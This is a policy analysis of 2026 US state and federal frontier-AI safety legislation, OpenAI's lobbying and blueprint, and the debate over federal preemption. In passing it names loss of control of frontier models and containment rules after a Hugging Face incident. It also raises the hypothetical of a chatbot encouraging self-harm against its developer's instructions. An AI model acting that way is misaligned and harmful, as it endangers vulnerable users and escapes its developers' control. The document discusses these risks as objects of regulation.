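- **SB 813** creates a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI systems. Senator McNerney's office, which speaks for the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Newsom signed it on 9 September.
- **AB 1405** requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers after that. Newsom signed it the same day.
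- **SB 1119** limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Newsom signed it on 10 September, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported.
- **AB 1864** makes companies that produce genetic material to order, and makers of the equipment for it, follow federal screening standards. Newsom signed it on 30 September, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

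Lehane admitted that "some of these bills we did not endorse in the past", without saying which. He attributed OpenAI's change of position to the recent jump in AI capabilities. The legislature had already passed all four bills, so his endorsement came too late to change their text, and it probably made little difference to the two that Newsom signed that day.

Newsom's office described the two auditing bills as the first of their kind in the country, so they had no counterpart to match. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them, arguing that a California-specific regime could add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI had warned Newsom about a patchwork a year earlier.

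Lehane answered that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". He still preferred independent technical assessments under federal rules, but thought California could help establish them until Congress acted. That is sensible for a technology that changes this quickly. But he offered no test for distinguishing a useful addition from policy creep, so a legislator in Boston could cite his September essay against his July one.

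### Brockman's money and OpenAI's policy

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It favours a national framework that would override state AI rules. OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given it $25 million, roughly a third of its funding, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of OpenAI. By May 2026 the network had spent well over $1 million opposing the US House campaign of Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who was the RAISE Act's lead sponsor.

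OpenAI named the RAISE Act in its June agenda as a model for other states, so its president was helping to pay for a campaign against the author of a law the company supported. OpenAI said on 1 June that it "does not direct the activities" of Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations". The $25 million came from the Brockmans personally, and an executive's donation does not by itself set company policy.

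The Revolving Door Project objects that The Wall Street Journal had reported that Lehane took part in "initial conversations" about the need to help shape industry-friendly policies. This does not show that OpenAI's statement was false, because Lehane could have joined those conversations without later running the organisation. But the statement does not address them. State legislators may care little who directs the spending. A legislator who plans a strict AI bill now knows that a group with money from OpenAI's president may spend heavily against the bill's sponsor.

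Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's positions are consistent if its constant aim is to influence who writes the rules. This is a good explanation of why OpenAI preferred California's text to the sponsor's in New York. It explains the September endorsements less well, since OpenAI had previously declined to back some of those bills.

### Matching laws and the patchwork

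Lawyers drew opposite conclusions from the Illinois law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the three states have created "essentially a national framework", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says Illinois adds to "an emerging patchwork".

The compliance work so far supports the first view. Latham & Watkins expects that developers with programmes for California and New York will need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. A developer that also hires an auditor can meet the main duties in all three states at once. The states have largely avoided conflicting rules on frontier safety without Congress, which weakens the claim that only preemption could prevent such conflicts.

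The match between California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act may not last. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators can write rules under the RAISE Act, whereas California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update definitions, so the two laws could diverge even if neither legislature wanted them to. Lehane can fairly say that a federal law would be more stable, though the present arrangement gives Congress little reason to hurry.

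All three states are also led by Democrats. Politico doubted that OpenAI could shape the remaining state laws without Republicans, and Lehane suggested that Republican states might emphasize children's safety more. OpenAI has since hired a Republican policy veteran to work on state policy in the Southeast, according to *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026).

Supporters of preemption also complain that a large state can set policy for people who never voted there. Matching laws don't address that complaint. Until Congress acts, Lehane's plan works only if developers in Texas or Florida follow standards that legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote.

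## The 2026 blueprint and the bills in Congress

Matching state laws could become a binding national standard only if Congress adopted them. OpenAI set out the terms it wanted in a blueprint published on 2 June 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. President Trump had signed an order the day before setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill with its own preemption terms.

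### What the blueprint would require

OpenAI started from the California, New York and Illinois laws. Under its blueprint, frontier developers would have to:

- evaluate their models for severe risks, reduce those risks and justify whatever risk remained
- publish safety frameworks and transparency reports
- hire an independent auditor every year, if they are large
- report critical safety incidents involving deployed models
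- protect the weights of unreleased models
- let employees report dangers without retaliation

The severe risks include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI.

The incident-reporting duty covered only deployed models, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in the following month, which began in a test. In September Lehane supported wider federal reporting but said OpenAI was still working out which incidents it should include.

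OpenAI also wanted CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but its role was "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its own response to them. It could still release a model that did badly, as under Lehane's March 2025 proposal, but the public would now learn the results.

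Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty". This would stop a slow agency from holding up a model indefinitely. But a cut to CAISI's budget could also weaken the testing requirement without any change in the law. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, similarly argues that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. OpenAI's best reply is that it wanted mandatory testing to begin only after CAISI had enough expertise and staff, but the blueprint does not specify who would decide when CAISI was ready.

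Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had been puzzled by OpenAI's March 2025 plan, called the 2026 blueprint reasonable. He thought that having a civilian agency run mostly unclassified tests would keep testing from turning into a licensing system, and that Trump's order raised that risk by classifying the process. Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, proposed rules modelled on aviation safety that would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

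The lack of a formal veto may not stop the government from blocking a release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, predicted that national security officials would act on a sufficiently alarming result with or without statutory authority. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had criticised the 2025 moratorium, described the episode in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) as an improvised response that gave the company no due process. A statutory power to block releases, with hearings and time limits, would have been more predictable for developers than no statutory power at all.

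### Does federal expertise justify preemption?

OpenAI's main argument for federal leadership was that the government has classified intelligence, experts in cyber and weapons defence, secure computing and ties to allied governments. The blueprint contrasts these resources with those of private companies, while Lehane's February article had compared them with those of states.

The need for secrecy is a strong argument for a federal testing programme, which can draw on classified research. But publishing a safety framework, protecting whistleblowers and reporting a break-in do not require classified information, and OpenAI would have left the yearly audits to private firms. Congress could therefore create a testing programme while leaving state disclosure laws alone.

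The government's expertise is also spread across many agencies. OpenAI asked Congress to give CAISI permanent legal authority, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers, which suggests that CAISI was not ready for the job. If CAISI followed Ball's advice and did most of its testing without classified material, the federal government's access to such material, one of its main advantages, would matter less.

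Bullock offers a better argument, which is that the federal government is more able to write and enforce detailed rules. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to define a good audit. Developers pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by being lenient. California requires safety frameworks but cannot easily make a company write a useful one, and he cites xAI's as cursory. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards and license auditors, and it has far more experience with complicated regulation than any state agency.

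This applies to the ordinary duties that the argument from secrecy does not cover. It still depends on the department wanting to do the work, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A federal floor could build the same expertise, and state laws would remain in force if federal officials neglected their duties.

### Three state laws under the blueprint

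OpenAI wrote that, with a "comprehensive federal framework in place", Congress should preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". The effect of that wording varies by state law.

**State audit requirements for frontier developers** would almost certainly be preempted under the blueprint. It includes annual audits, and a state audit of how a developer handles catastrophic risks would address the same risks. Stricter state audits would also be preempted, because OpenAI wanted a single national framework. It is less clear whether the blueprint would preempt a state law that regulates the auditors, such as California's new registry, or one that covers a danger missing from the federal list.

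**A law on children's chatbots** would probably survive preemption, since OpenAI lists youth protection among the areas left to states. A law that makes a developer test the underlying model before release is a harder case. The blueprint lists misalignment as a risk, and a chatbot that encourages self-harm against its developer's instructions could count as misaligned. A developer might argue that the state was regulating the same risk, though that argument would be hard to apply to most child safety laws.

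**A law on biased hiring software** would also probably survive, because discrimination is not among the severe risks. But OpenAI's examples of areas for the states are youth protection, electricity and the environment, and AI education, which leaves out civil rights and employment. The omission was probably not meant to change the policy, since the list is only illustrative and Lehane had assigned both areas to the states in his February article. Still, a court would read the statute that Congress passed and give little weight to an opinion article by a company executive.

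The blueprint also doesn't specify whether a framework is "in place" when the president signs the law or when CAISI can do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology warns in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) of a gap between the end of state laws and the start of a working federal system. Congress can preempt state laws with a single sentence, but developing testing methods and training enough qualified auditors could take years. OpenAI can fairly reply that it put the framework before preemption and proposed introducing CAISI's duties in stages. That answers the objection only if the statute keeps state laws in force until specified parts of the federal system are running.

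### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the 269-page *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It exempted laws on the use of AI. Trahan's office said in an explanatory document that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier safety laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have preempted a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

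Bullock called this the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought the draft would do more harm than good as written because it preempted too much. In the draft, "development" included training, fine-tuning and testing before release. He expected courts to look at a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that a federal statute on slaughterhouses preempted a California ban on selling certain pork, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a chatbot law that a company could satisfy only by retraining its model might count as a law on development.

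He thought the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's new law on automated decisions and a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also have stopped states from passing new laws on AI development during three years of rapid progress. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn the existing floor "into a federal ceiling".

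The sponsors' best reply was to rewrite the clause. On 23 July they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification related to those risks
- reporting of safety incidents

States would keep laws on children, general laws that do not target AI developers, and rules for businesses that use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the three frontier safety laws as the clause's targets. Bullock had said that replacing state transparency, audit and reporting rules with federal versions would be "a very reasonable compromise", and this comes close to it. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

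The FRONTIER Act would preempt less than OpenAI's blueprint. The blueprint would bar states from regulating certain risks at all, including the loss of control of a frontier model. The bill would bar certain types of rule, namely disclosure, audit and incident-reporting requirements. New York could not demand another report on loss of control, but it could perhaps require an emergency "kill switch". A developer might still persuade a court that such a requirement conflicted with the federal scheme.

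The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, is tougher on the states in one respect, because its preemption section has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's preemption would have expired after three years. Trahan's office clearly meant the clause to cover California's SB 53, but the clause uses the word "new", and California could argue that obligations already in force are not new.

### Would federal officials enforce the rules?

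Mowshowitz called OpenAI's blueprint "highly reasonable" and said he would seriously consider a deal like it. But he thought fines of $1 million, or perhaps even $1 billion, were too small to control the largest developers, and he feared federal officials might ignore violations or punish them selectively. He also expected Congress to water down state laws that were already weak. If it then preempted all state action on frontier risk and never revisited the subject, the country would, in his view, have given up a great deal for modest transparency.

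OpenAI had partly anticipated this. It called the three state laws a foundation and "not its endpoint", wanted enforceable penalties, and rejected "blanket safe harbors" from liability. But it stated these as principles, without amounts or procedures, so they do not meet his objection by themselves.

The FRONTIER Act goes further, with fines of up to $1 million per violation that could accrue every day. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation. State attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal rules, which would help if the federal government did nothing. But a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold, so a federal attorney general could take over a case and pursue it weakly.

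The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals if the danger continued. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison. OpenAI had declined to give CAISI the power to stop a release, which the bill would give to the secretary for use only in an emergency.

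The FRONTIER Act does less to avoid a gap between preemption and working federal rules. Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing assessors. The preemption section sets no later start date, so the state laws could lose force months before those rules existed.

### A floor or a ceiling

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act still wanted a single standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said the act would replace a "fifty-state patchwork", though only three states had passed frontier safety laws.

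Others wanted Congress to let states go further. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Encode AI asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a strong federal floor. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency authority over dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for her state to set its own safeguards.

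Trahan's own revisions, also dated 19 November, would keep stronger state laws. This was a substantial change for her, since she had accepted preemption in June to get a bipartisan bill. The change also removes much of what Obernolte gained from the compromise, after he had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption.

The three examples show how far the main proposals differ:

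| Proposal | Audit duty for frontier developers | Law on children's chatbots | Law on biased hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Overridden | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| Great American AI Act draft | Overridden for three years | Unclear if compliance requires retraining the model | Employers' duties probably kept; duties on how developers build models at risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Overridden | Kept | Probably kept |
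| SAFE AI Act outline | Kept if stronger | Kept if stronger | Kept if stronger |

### What Lehane asked for in the autumn

In his essay of 9 September, Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and wrote that Congress should act before it adjourned. He wanted the rules to cover only the few well-resourced frontier laboratories. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop, which went beyond the blueprint's request that CAISI inform decisions about the pace of AI.

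Lehane summarised the blueprint's proposals on testing, cybersecurity, incident reports and national preparedness but did not mention preemption, which the blueprint also proposes. He urged states to keep raising their standards "until Congress acts", which implies that their role would then shrink, and he still described reverse federalism as the route to a federal law. These remarks are consistent with the June position but do not settle whether OpenAI would support a strong federal law that let California go further.

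Lehane came closest to an answer when he wrote that OpenAI expected to support bills that "materially" raised the safety bar, even if it would have designed them differently. He mentioned several serious proposals in Congress but named none. The FRONTIER Act fits OpenAI's published terms fairly well because it combines federal duties with preemption. The SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revisions came after the essay and conflict with the blueprint's call for one national framework. Lehane might accept them as a compromise, but he would have to give up the preemption he had sought since March 2025.

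His November memo on the 2028 presidential election adds little on this point. According to Stanciuc, Lehane urged candidates to find a "third path" between AI "without speed limits" and control by a "self-appointed elite". He posed five questions for them, on safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and competition with China. None was specifically about the division of power between Washington and the states. He also warned about a moratorium on data centres, which he compared to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq.

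### The bills' prospects

The part of OpenAI's programme that least affects state law made early progress. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced an Obernolte bill to give CAISI a basis in statute, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act went to the same committee and to Energy and Commerce the day it was introduced. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the bill, wanted a committee vote in September and new rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. In early September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in Energy and Commerce. By 19 November the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had released only an outline and were still seeking advice on the text.

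Any bill that has not become law lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Democrats then take control of Congress and will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. That makes a federal floor, which Trahan, Jacobs and Beyer now favour, more likely. A federal ceiling is still possible, because Peters and Subramanyam, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act with its preemption clause, are also Democrats.

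Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach sixty in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Trump has asked Congress for a law that overrides conflicting state rules, so Democratic leaders will find it easier to stop a federal ceiling than to enact a floor. If neither side gives way, the state laws will stay in force.
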